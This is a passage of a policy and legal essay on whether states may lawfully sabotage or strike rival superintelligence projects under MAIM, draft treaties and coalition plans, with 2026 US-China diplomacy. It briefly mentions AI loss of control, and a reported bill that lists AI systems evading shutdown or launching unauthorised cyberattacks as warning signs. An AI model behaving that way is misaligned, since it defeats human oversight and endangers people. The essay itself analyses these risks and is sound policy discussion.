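Hendrycks and Khoja quote the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr as calling threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". They reply that the phrase better describes a state that pursues total dominance through superintelligence, and that a rival threatening to sabotage the project is defending itself and trying to preserve a balance of power. They concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but expect this to change as officials understand the danger. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

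The UN Charter does not use the phrase "act of war", but Article 2(4) requires states to refrain from the threat or use of force against one another. The two main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Customary law also requires force in self-defence to be necessary and proportionate. To bring sabotage by force within Article 51, Hendrycks and Khoja would need to show that building superintelligence is an armed attack, or comes close enough to one.

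The precedents are against these proposals. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, ruling on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, found that no rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted it. When the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962, American government lawyers chose not to justify the naval blockade as self-defence and relied instead on a vote of the Organization of American States, a regional body. They hesitated to call missiles 90 miles from Florida an armed attack, and it would be much harder to call a data centre one.

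A state that used superintelligence to disable a rival's nuclear forces would plainly be using force, and the victim would have every right to respond but might no longer be able to. This is the strongest part of Hendrycks and Khoja's case, because the UN Charter's rule on self-defence is of little use to a country that the first attack leaves unable to defend itself.

Article 2(4) also forbids threats of force. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice advised that declaring a readiness to use force is unlawful if the force itself would be. A government that published an escalation ladder ending in missile strikes could therefore breach the Charter without carrying out a strike.

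Loss of control fits the idea of an armed attack even less well, because no state intends an attack. The closest comparison may be the 1967 accident in which the Liberian-registered tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil before it reached the coast. No government protested, and international lawyers cite the case as an example of necessity, a plea that can excuse an otherwise unlawful act in the face of grave and imminent peril. However, the ship lay outside any country's territory, and lawyers generally agree that necessity cannot excuse aggression against another state. The plea might help a government that had secretly corrupted a training run, but it would hardly help one that had bombed the suburbs of a foreign city.

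### How near the danger must be

Many governments accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent, but others read Article 51 of the UN Charter literally and hold that a state must wait until it is attacked. The traditional test comes from the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

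Hendrycks and Khoja write that powerful nations would see a rival with sole access to superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. But states would sabotage the project before the rival had that access. If an intelligence recursion took two years, a state that attacked in the first month would have had plenty of time to deliberate and try other means. Waiting until the last month would make Webster's test easier to satisfy, so the law encourages delay, but by then an attack might come too late.

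Some lawyers, and American administrations since the early 2000s, have argued for a looser test of imminence that also considers how grave the harm would be and whether the state will get another chance to prevent it. If a superintelligence could remove a country's ability to defend itself, its last chance to act might come well before any attack. This is probably the best legal argument for MAIM. It could justify a strike late in a recursion if the evidence was strong and the rival had refused to negotiate, but it would do little to justify an attack on a half-built cluster. Rivals at similar stages could also use the argument against each other.

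Grimal and Pollard (2022), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, would relax the imminence test for other reasons. They argue that AI systems should be able to authorise pre-emptive self-defence against grave threats that are not imminent. They recognise that this is far from the mainstream view and call it "highly provocative".

The legality of a strike on a Chinese AGI project would depend heavily on its aim. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, describes the CNAS report as suggesting strikes to keep China from reaching AGI first. The entry overstates the report, which recommended an exercise, but a strike with the aim it describes would fail either test of imminence, because reaching AGI first is not an attack on anyone.

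### The strike on Osirak

Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981 is the closest precedent, and Yudkowsky cites it. Israel said that Iraq, which considered itself at war with Israel, was building the reactor to make nuclear weapons. It also said that bombing the reactor once it was running could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israel was arguing that this was its last chance to strike, and a state that fears recursive self-improvement in a rival's AI could argue much the same.

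The Security Council rejected Israel's claim that its 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor was self-defence. Twelve days after the strike, it unanimously passed Resolution 487, with the United States voting in favour. The resolution strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter, recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme and noted that Iraq had accepted international inspection. A state that attacked a data centre whose owner refused all inspection would have a somewhat better case than Israel had on that point, but a worse one if it had no long-standing state of war with its target.

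Yudkowsky argues that without Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Some historians think the strike pushed Iraq into a larger, secret weapons programme. Either way, the results would not settle whether the strike was lawful.

Later cases give Hendrycks and Khoja some support on changing norms. In 2007 Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria, and hardly any government protested, though Syria denied that the building was a reactor and Israel did not admit the attack until 2018. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the G7 affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. The Security Council did not condemn the strikes, but the United States could have vetoed a resolution, and many international lawyers called them illegal. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes as a precedent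 for the attacks their treaty would permit.

Governments seem more tolerant of attacks on a weaker state's suspected weapons programme than they were in 1981. But none of the three targets had nuclear weapons or a Security Council veto, and governments friendly to the attackers may have been excusing an ally rather than accepting a rule that China could also invoke.

### Which rungs count as force

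A state could take some steps on the escalation ladder without using force in the legal sense. Hendrycks and colleagues' examples of sabotage include stealing model weights, covertly degrading training runs and making GPUs fail more often. The classifications below are judgments, since courts have decided almost nothing about cyberattacks.

| Act | Does it count as force? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
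| Spying, or stealing model weights | Almost certainly not | International law has no general ban on espionage, though the target's own law will forbid it |
| Corrupting a training run | Probably not | Nothing is physically broken, but it may be unlawful interference in another state |
| Making GPUs burn out | Probably, if the damage is large | The effect resembles that of a bomb or an arsonist |
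| Cutting power to a data centre | Depends on the consequences | A short outage differs from one that also shuts down a hospital |
| Missile strike | Yes, and almost certainly an armed attack | Physical destruction on another state's territory |
| Attacks on targets unconnected with AI | Yes, if violent | Sanctions, by contrast, are generally not force |

Stuxnet is the most useful precedent for the third row. The *Tallinn Manual*, a 2013 study of cyberwarfare, classes the worm's damage to Iran's centrifuges as a use of force but records disagreement among its lawyers over whether it was an armed attack. The difference matters because most lawyers think a state may respond with force only to an armed attack. The United States takes the broader view that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence.

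Purely digital damage may also count. *Internet Attacks*, a 2001 paper on rules for responding to hacking, argues that the United States could respond with military force if another state used computer viruses to destroy or significantly damage the New York Stock Exchange. On that view, wrecking a training run worth billions of dollars might also justify a missile strike. The middle rungs are therefore legally riskier than they look, because a saboteur might believe it had stayed below the threshold while its victim sincerely believed otherwise.

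The same paper notes that customary law forbids using force as punishment or retaliation. This is a legal problem for the fifth rung, which threatens things unconnected with AI. It also weakens the idea that MAIM could deter a determined racer by threatening a violent penalty on top of the loss of its project. Sanctions would be the lawful way to add a penalty.

The rules change once a war has begun. Iran struck Amazon's cloud facilities in the Gulf during the fighting of March 2026, amid claims that commercial clouds might be supporting AI-assisted targeting. In *Bombing Clouds* (2026), Anne-Marie Buzatu argues that a commercial data centre supporting military AI may, in some circumstances, be a legitimate military target. Her argument concerns how states may fight a war, and does not give them the right to start one over a data centre. Lawyers have written very little about peacetime strikes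 meant to stop an AI project, so most of the argument relies on analogies with reactors and missiles.

### Who could approve a strike

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council could authorise force without waiting for an armed attack. It needs only to find a threat to the peace, and it could decide that a superintelligence project is one. In 1990 it authorised the war to free Kuwait. It has imposed sanctions over North Korea's nuclear programme since 2006 but has never authorised a strike.

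Any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, are both permanent members, so each could block approval for an attack on its own data centres. Each could also veto a condemnation if it attacked first. The Charter makes parties to a dispute abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on force. The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, could recommend action or censure an attacker, but its recommendations are not binding. Regional bodies, such as the one that approved the blockade of Cuba, are supposed to get the Council's authorisation before they use force.

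The Council would be most useful in a case like Yudkowsky's North Korean one. If the United States and China both feared a third country's project, they could ask Britain, France and Russia to join them in authorising a strike. If the project were Russia's, the Council would be deadlocked again, and the coalition would have to rely on self-defence.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the main standoff to be between Washington and Beijing. No institution could approve a strike by either government in advance, so each would judge its own case, as it does now when it claims self-defence.

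### What a treaty could change

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues tries to solve the legal problem through the parties' consent. In the version on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Article XII declares superintelligence development anywhere on earth a threat to all parties and invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Parties agree in advance that a proper Protective Action is not aggression.

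Consent can make foreign force lawful, as when a government invites another's army in to fight rebels, but consent given years ahead is more doubtful. Under the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved a right to take action to restore the constitutional order of Cyprus. Turkey relied on this right when it invaded in 1974. Lawyers still argue about whether "action" included force, and Turkish troops are still on the island. The African Union's founding treaty is more cautious. It lets the Union intervene in a member state over grave crimes such as genocide, but only if the members' assembly decides to. Like the Cyprus treaty, Article XII lets one party act on its own judgment, though it forbids annexation.

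Two legal doubts would remain even between parties to the treaty. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' obligations under the Charter prevail over conflicting treaties, so a court might refuse to let states waive the ban on force by treaty. A government might also withdraw its consent on learning that bombers were on the way, and many lawyers think consent must exist at the time of the attack.

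The treaty could reduce the danger even without settling either doubt. A country that had accepted the limits, received a warning and seen the evidence would have less reason to treat a strike as the start of a general war. But Article XII protects civilians rather loosely. It requires parties to minimise harm to them "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", though the ordinary laws of war would apply regardless.

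Parties to a treaty can agree among themselves that superintelligence threatens them all, but they cannot remove a non-signatory's protection under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. Scher and colleagues cite Chapter VII as a precedent for protective action, but it gives that power to the Security Council, so it does not help a treaty member that attacks alone. Yudkowsky conceded in 2023 that most agreements bind only their signatories and that an alliance declaring its intent to strike an outsider would be doing something extraordinary. He thought it justified because he expected everyone to die otherwise, which is a moral argument for going beyond existing law.

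## Who would be bound, and what governments have said

An alliance that bombed an outsider's data centre would be enforcing a rule the outsider had never accepted. The outsider would have a greater grievance if the alliance's members were training the same kind of AI themselves. A comparison of the proposals should therefore cover who has to stop and what the enforcing states give up.

Yudkowsky's ban would apply to everyone, including the states that declare it. The draft treaty would also bind its own members, and would put pressure on countries that stay out. Under MAIM, no great power has to accept a rule, because each is restrained by the other's threat. Hendrycks and colleagues would deny chips to "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, instead of trying to deter them.

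A country such as Brazil or Indonesia is not a pariah, but it could not credibly threaten an American or Chinese project. MAIM would protect it from domination only as a side effect of the rivalry between stronger states. Some writers want such countries to band together and force the superpowers to stop.

The narrowest approach restricts foreigners and leaves domestic companies alone, which roughly describes American chip policy. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

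| Approach | Who has to stop | What the enforcing states give up |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's ban | Everyone, including governments and armies | All their large training runs |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Everyone, with pressure on countries that stay out | Training above the treaty's ceiling |
| MAIM | Great powers, each because of its rival's threat | Their own bids for dominance, but not ordinary AI |
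| Coalition of middle powers | Everyone, superpowers included | Their own dangerous AI research, and some trade |
| Chip controls alone | Selected foreign buyers | Some export sales |

### States that never agreed

Scher and colleagues think the United States and China could together bring other AI developers into their agreement, or hold them back enough that they posed no threat, using incentives first and economic sanctions where incentives failed. Two governments would in effect decide for about 190 others. India, the world's most populous country, might lose the right to train a large model and have no seat on the council that decided this.

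The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the usual precedent for an unequal rule. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons. The other members promised not to build any, in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament talks. Nearly every country joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three have nuclear weapons. The treaty shows that many states will accept an unequal bargain if they get something for it, but it is a weak model for a ban that would fail with even one exception.

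MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) instead compares the coalition to former enemies who formed a defensive alliance against an urgent common threat. Nobody expects an alliance to get the consent of the country it is defending against, so the comparison removes much of the objection. But a wartime alliance usually faces an enemy that has attacked or clearly intends to. A country that trains a large model may only want better medical software, and its government may sincerely believe the danger isn't real.

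A better reply is that consent matters on both sides. People in Kenya have not agreed to let a laboratory in California or Beijing risk killing them. If the chance of that is anywhere near 10%, the project wrongs them far more than inspections would wrong the country that hosts it. This reply depends on the estimate of danger, and a government that puts the risk at one in a million will see it as a pretext.

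The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The second condition would give the public some say in ending the ban, but the statement does not specify which countries' publics must agree. Majority support in the United States would not mean that Kenyans had consented.

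### Allies and hosts

American companies also use data centres abroad. If one of them were running part of an intelligence recursion, a rival trying to stop it would have to disable that site too. The host country would then suffer an attack over a project its government did not control and perhaps knew little about. Iran's strikes on Amazon's facilities in the Gulf in March 2026 were part of an ordinary war, but they show how a country can become a target because of the companies it hosts.

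An ally also has reason to worry if nobody attacks and the American project succeeds. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, an American export-control directive in June 2026 required Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A country that relied on an American superintelligence for its defence would depend on a government able to cut it off at short notice.

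MAIM's supporters can fairly argue that the stalemate helps US allies, because an American strategic monopoly would leave France as helpless as Russia. Allies could also bargain by refusing to host the largest training clusters, or by insisting on knowing what the clusters are for.

Forethought, a research group, has looked for ways weaker states could keep some leverage over a superpower. It recommends that they build factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors, which powerful AI would need, and that those with nuclear weapons keep a force able to survive a first strike. It also mentions the idea of placing American data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space, so that other countries could hold the United States to its promises. This would extend the mutual vulnerability of MAIM to countries other than China. It is hard to see why the United States would agree unless it badly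 needed something in return, such as chips or electricity. In the longer term, Forethought hopes the superintelligence itself would refuse to crush middle powers, which assumes that someone can control its goals and that its makers would be generous.

### One rule for rivals and another at home

A government that threatened foreign laboratories while its own companies raced would look hypocritical and undermine its threat. If China stopped because of an American warning and American companies carried on, those companies would gain the dominance China feared. A one-sided red line therefore gives the rival more reason to hide its project than to end it.

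Hendrycks and colleagues have a good answer to the concern that the United States or China would exempt its own projects. MAIM does not depend on either government behaving consistently, because each can sabotage the other's projects. This doesn't help a country that has no means of sabotage. The strategy also includes a plan to make the United States more competitive, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that it will keep "the broader Western world" at the forefront. Officials in Beijing could reasonably ask whether the restraint would be mutual.

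An essay in the online magazine Persuasion argues instead that the United States should start by banning superintelligence at home, and also adopt a policy of preventing it elsewhere through an international agreement. It calls for acting quickly because better algorithms and smaller chips could make such projects too small to monitor within a few years.

Congress has a bill of this kind. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on 23 September 2026, and it would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI* (2026), from a Hong Kong news site, gives more of the terms:

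- The bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in most fields, or that could plan to disempower humanity or overthrow the American government.
- It also forbids systems that show warning signs, such as evading shutdown, launching unauthorised cyberattacks or improving themselves recursively.
- Developers would have to pause work on systems trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations until the new department had a safety review running.
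- Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could dissolve an offending company and seize its assets.
- The government would have to seek international agreements on AI safety, which HK01 thinks could mean restrictions on countries that kept building such systems outside the framework.

The threshold for the pause is ten times the draft treaty's ceiling on training. But the ban on superintelligence is permanent, whereas the treaty would allow superintelligence once researchers had solved the safety problems. The reported terms include no threat of force against anyone abroad.

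The bill is far from becoming law. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reported after the November midterm elections that both versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee. The Democrats won both chambers, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's sponsors, wants a pause to be their first priority in January. Sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, and Donald Trump could veto it. Public opinion is more favorable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for that position, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll was broadly consistent with its result.

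A domestic ban would be much better evidence of good faith to China than a speech, because American companies would lose a lot of money by obeying it. It would not reassure China completely, since a company might cheat and a later Congress could repeal the law.

### Whether a red line would freeze the present order

Wildeford and Delaney object on America's behalf that MAIM would freeze the balance of power. Weaker countries could also object to the freeze, because they are near the bottom and may want the balance to change, and a standoff between two AI superpowers offers them no obvious way up.

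Much of this overstates how much a red line against recursion would prevent. It would rule out one route to total dominance and leave the others open. China could still overtake the United States in manufacturing, and India could still become a much greater power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop Japan and Germany from becoming rich and influential without nuclear weapons.

The hope for a more liberal world order also has to survive the risks of the race. Suppose an American reader values a world led by the United States at 100, a world led by China at minus 100, and the present balance at 0. If the United States has a 70% chance of winning the race, racing is worth 40. Now add a chance $x$ that the race ends in a catastrophe worth minus 1,000. Racing beats the present balance only if

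$$40(1-x) > 1{,}000x$$

which requires $x$ to be below about 4%. Someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely can consistently reject the freeze, but anyone who accepts the 10% risk that Scher and colleagues describe should prefer it, even with these favourable odds of victory.

For weaker states, the more lasting problem comes at the end of the standoff, when the great powers are supposed to begin their supervised recursion together. Countries outside the arrangement would have to trust two governments instead of one. That is somewhat safer, because each government would want to stop the other from taking everything, but the two might also agree to divide the gains between themselves.

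### What weaker states could threaten

*Middle power* usually means a state with real economic or diplomatic weight that is not a superpower. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that scholars have never agreed on a definition. Writers on AI use the term more narrowly. NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* counts Australia, Canada, and countries in Europe and parts of Asia as middle powers. It argues that building international safety frameworks now falls to them because the two superpowers have put their own interests first.

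The boldest plan for such countries came in November 2025, in a paper by people at ControlAI, a campaign group, and the AI company Conjecture. They wanted to know how a coalition could get everyone to accept limits on AI research if neither superpower joined at the start. They proposed that its members do the following:

1. Stop selling AI hardware and software to non-members, and stop buying AI services from them.
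2. Agree on red lines for AI research, with a penalty attached to each, so that all members respond together and share the cost of any retaliation.
3. Raise the penalties as a country's research becomes more dangerous, from tighter export controls to sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
4. Recognise extremely dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack, which would let members claim a right of self-defence.

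The agreement would take effect only when its signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. This threshold protects early members, who would otherwise face the superpowers alone. By rough figures for 2025, the European Union and Japan together would just meet the output threshold but have only about 7% of the world's population. With India, they would meet both.

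The disadvantages of staying outside the coalition would increase as it grew. The hope is that either Washington or Beijing would eventually join because doing so would hurt its rival.

The plan would work best early. Suppose a superpower values dominance at 100 and halting at 0, and the coalition's embargo reduces the value of racing by 15 whether or not the superpower wins. If its leaders think they have a 10% chance of dominance, racing has an expected value of −5 (10 − 15), and they should stop. If they think the chance is 60%, the expected value is 45 and the embargo fails. The plan's proponents accept this and say that more extreme measures might then be necessary, because a leader who expects total victory will put up with enormous temporary losses.

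Anton Leicht, who writes about AI and geopolitics, considers the plan unworkable. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he praises the paper for being honest about what the plan would take, but says it has no off-ramps and offers large rewards to any member that defects. The United States could break up the coalition one member at a time, for example by offering Japan a security guarantee or threatening Canada with tariffs. He also thinks Americans would rightly take offence at foreigners trying to regulate their economy without their votes. Defenders of the plan suggest heavy penalties for defectors, and say members would also need to believe deeply in the danger, including that of permanent domination by the United States or China. Without that belief the penalties probably would not hold, since the same wavering governments would have to impose them.

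Most middle powers could not sabotage a project in Nevada or Inner Mongolia, but some could withhold supplies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI processors need. Leicht grants that countries in this position have real leverage, although he thinks using it would be economically suicidal.

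Withholding supplies would also take effect slowly, because chips already in a data centre keep working. An embargo would slow the next generation of projects much more than one nearing completion. A government desperate enough to accept the economic damage would probably act only after its rival had the hardware it needed. The United States controls part of this leverage itself, because its export rules cover some chip-making equipment that foreign companies build abroad, as Brookings notes.

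Leicht argues that middle powers should give up on steering superintelligence and prepare for its effects by defending themselves against misuse and protecting their economies. He warns that neglecting these preparations could make the world more dangerous, because countries that felt threatened enough might try to halt AI development after all. His advice has little to offer a country that expects superintelligence to kill everyone, though it suits one that expects to survive in a poorer and weaker state.

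Recent diplomacy partly supports his pessimism. On 21 November 2026, 128 states meeting in Geneva agreed only to work toward an accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. Nearly 100 of them had wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The forum works by consensus, so one state could block the majority. A coalition that did not need the superpowers' signatures would avoid that problem but would have to confront them.

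### Washington's refusal to slow down

As of late November 2026, no government was publicly reported to have declared that it would disable a rival's superintelligence project, though private warnings may exist. Public statements by American and Chinese officials mostly pointed away from such a threat.

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that whoever won the contest for superintelligence would be the overall winner, and that the United States was well ahead of China, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control the technology. He also said there was no reason to pause its development and urged each country to regulate for itself, according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects'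 globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. At the same meeting the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for international cooperation and said that no single nation should dominate AI. On 26 September Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Other leaders at the United Nations that week wanted more restraint. In *Statement*, for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation required practical solutions. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, made a similar appeal for an outright prohibition in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). ControlAI staff had helped to write the plan for middle powers.

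The American position clearly rules out the draft treaty, with its international inspectors and council. It does not rule out a red line that Washington draws alone, because that would need no global regulator. But a president who describes the technology as almost completely good would find it hard to explain why a Chinese version justified an attack. He would have to argue that the technology was dangerous because China had it, which reflects a fear of domination but not a fear of losing control of the technology.

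Trump's talk of a contest with one winner is also close to the premise of MAIM. If Chinese leaders took it literally, Hendrycks and colleagues would expect them to prepare to sabotage American projects. But leaders often exaggerate the stakes of a competition, and Beijing may well have discounted the remark.

Domestically, the administration chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed an accord that he called morally binding, though it has no legal force. Mark Zuckerberg, quoted by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV in *Un model chinez de IA a oferit instrucțiuni pentru arme biologice*, said companies would assess their own risks, bring in outside auditors and evaluators, and have their boards independently review the auditors' reports. As he described them, the commitments cover how companies supervise their own systems but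 do not limit how capable those systems may become.

In October the White House created a Super Intelligence Force to put the accord into practice with the six companies. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force and may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. Standards that the companies wrote for themselves would do little to reassure a foreign government worried about recursive self-improvement in the United States. Audits, however, might eventually produce evidence that Washington could share.

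### Beijing's response

China also declined to slow down. In mid-September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, dismissed American executives' calls for restrictions as fear-mongering and a Cold War strategy. This account comes from *Global AI War* (2026), a compilation of other outlets' reports by the Bulgarian site Fakti, so the exact wording is uncertain. The compilation also reports that Xi Jinping had earlier called for more international oversight of AI. These positions are consistent if Beijing wants rules that bind everyone and suspects that a pause proposed by the leading American companies would mainly hold China back.

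Guo was responding to calls to slow down, and the Global Times article denounced the CNAS report over its discussion of strikes, so neither assessed MAIM. Mazarr's summary of Chinese experts' views is more relevant. He writes that, by most accounts, they expect a gradual race with no sudden defeat, and that they think freely available models have a long-term advantage in winning influence around the world.

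If that is right, under the sabotage framework Chinese officials would have to prepare for a danger that few of them expect. They would have little reason to threaten American data centres now, and some reason to see the framework as an American idea that could justify attacks on theirs. But Mazarr is summarising other people's reports, and expert opinion may differ from what the military plans in secret. Chinese companies also show some interest in building superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* notes that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap toward it with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, had used the example to argue that China would not join a pause.

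Beijing's most concrete complaint in 2026 was about chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that both the foreign and commerce ministries opposed the American rules of 16 November. Chip controls slow a rival's AI without damaging anything on its territory, so for now they serve part of the purpose that MAIM assigns to sabotage, but only against China.

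### The talks between them

After a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced on 25 September that they would set up a channel for AI safety, and the American side said the leaders had also agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's statement still referred to an AI dialogue.

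The change of name could make it harder to draw a red line. If American officials use "superintelligence" for every chatbot and image generator, declaring superintelligence intolerable no longer has a clear meaning in diplomacy. Negotiators would have to describe the forbidden activity, such as fully automated AI research, but a workable red line requires that anyway.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times, Xi said the two countries should work together on safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The new understanding is broader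 but less formal than the 2024 written statement in which Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Bessent also said the understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. He called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said hackers were using in cyberattacks. The understanding concerns who gives orders in war, so a laboratory could hand all its research to AI systems and still comply.

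*Superintelligence Strategy* was meant to restrain the race to superintelligence, and one of its three authors, Alexandr Wang, now holds a senior post in that race as Meta's chief AI officer. A few days after the meeting, he published an essay, *Superintelligence is Arriving*. He wrote that he found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, and that researchers would have to depart from the default path. Ansari shared the essay and repeated her call for a ban.

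The safety channel could still be useful under MAIM, because a government that lost control of a system, or found that somebody had corrupted its training runs, could use it to ask its rival for an explanation before retaliating. The two presidents were due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, which listed AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes.
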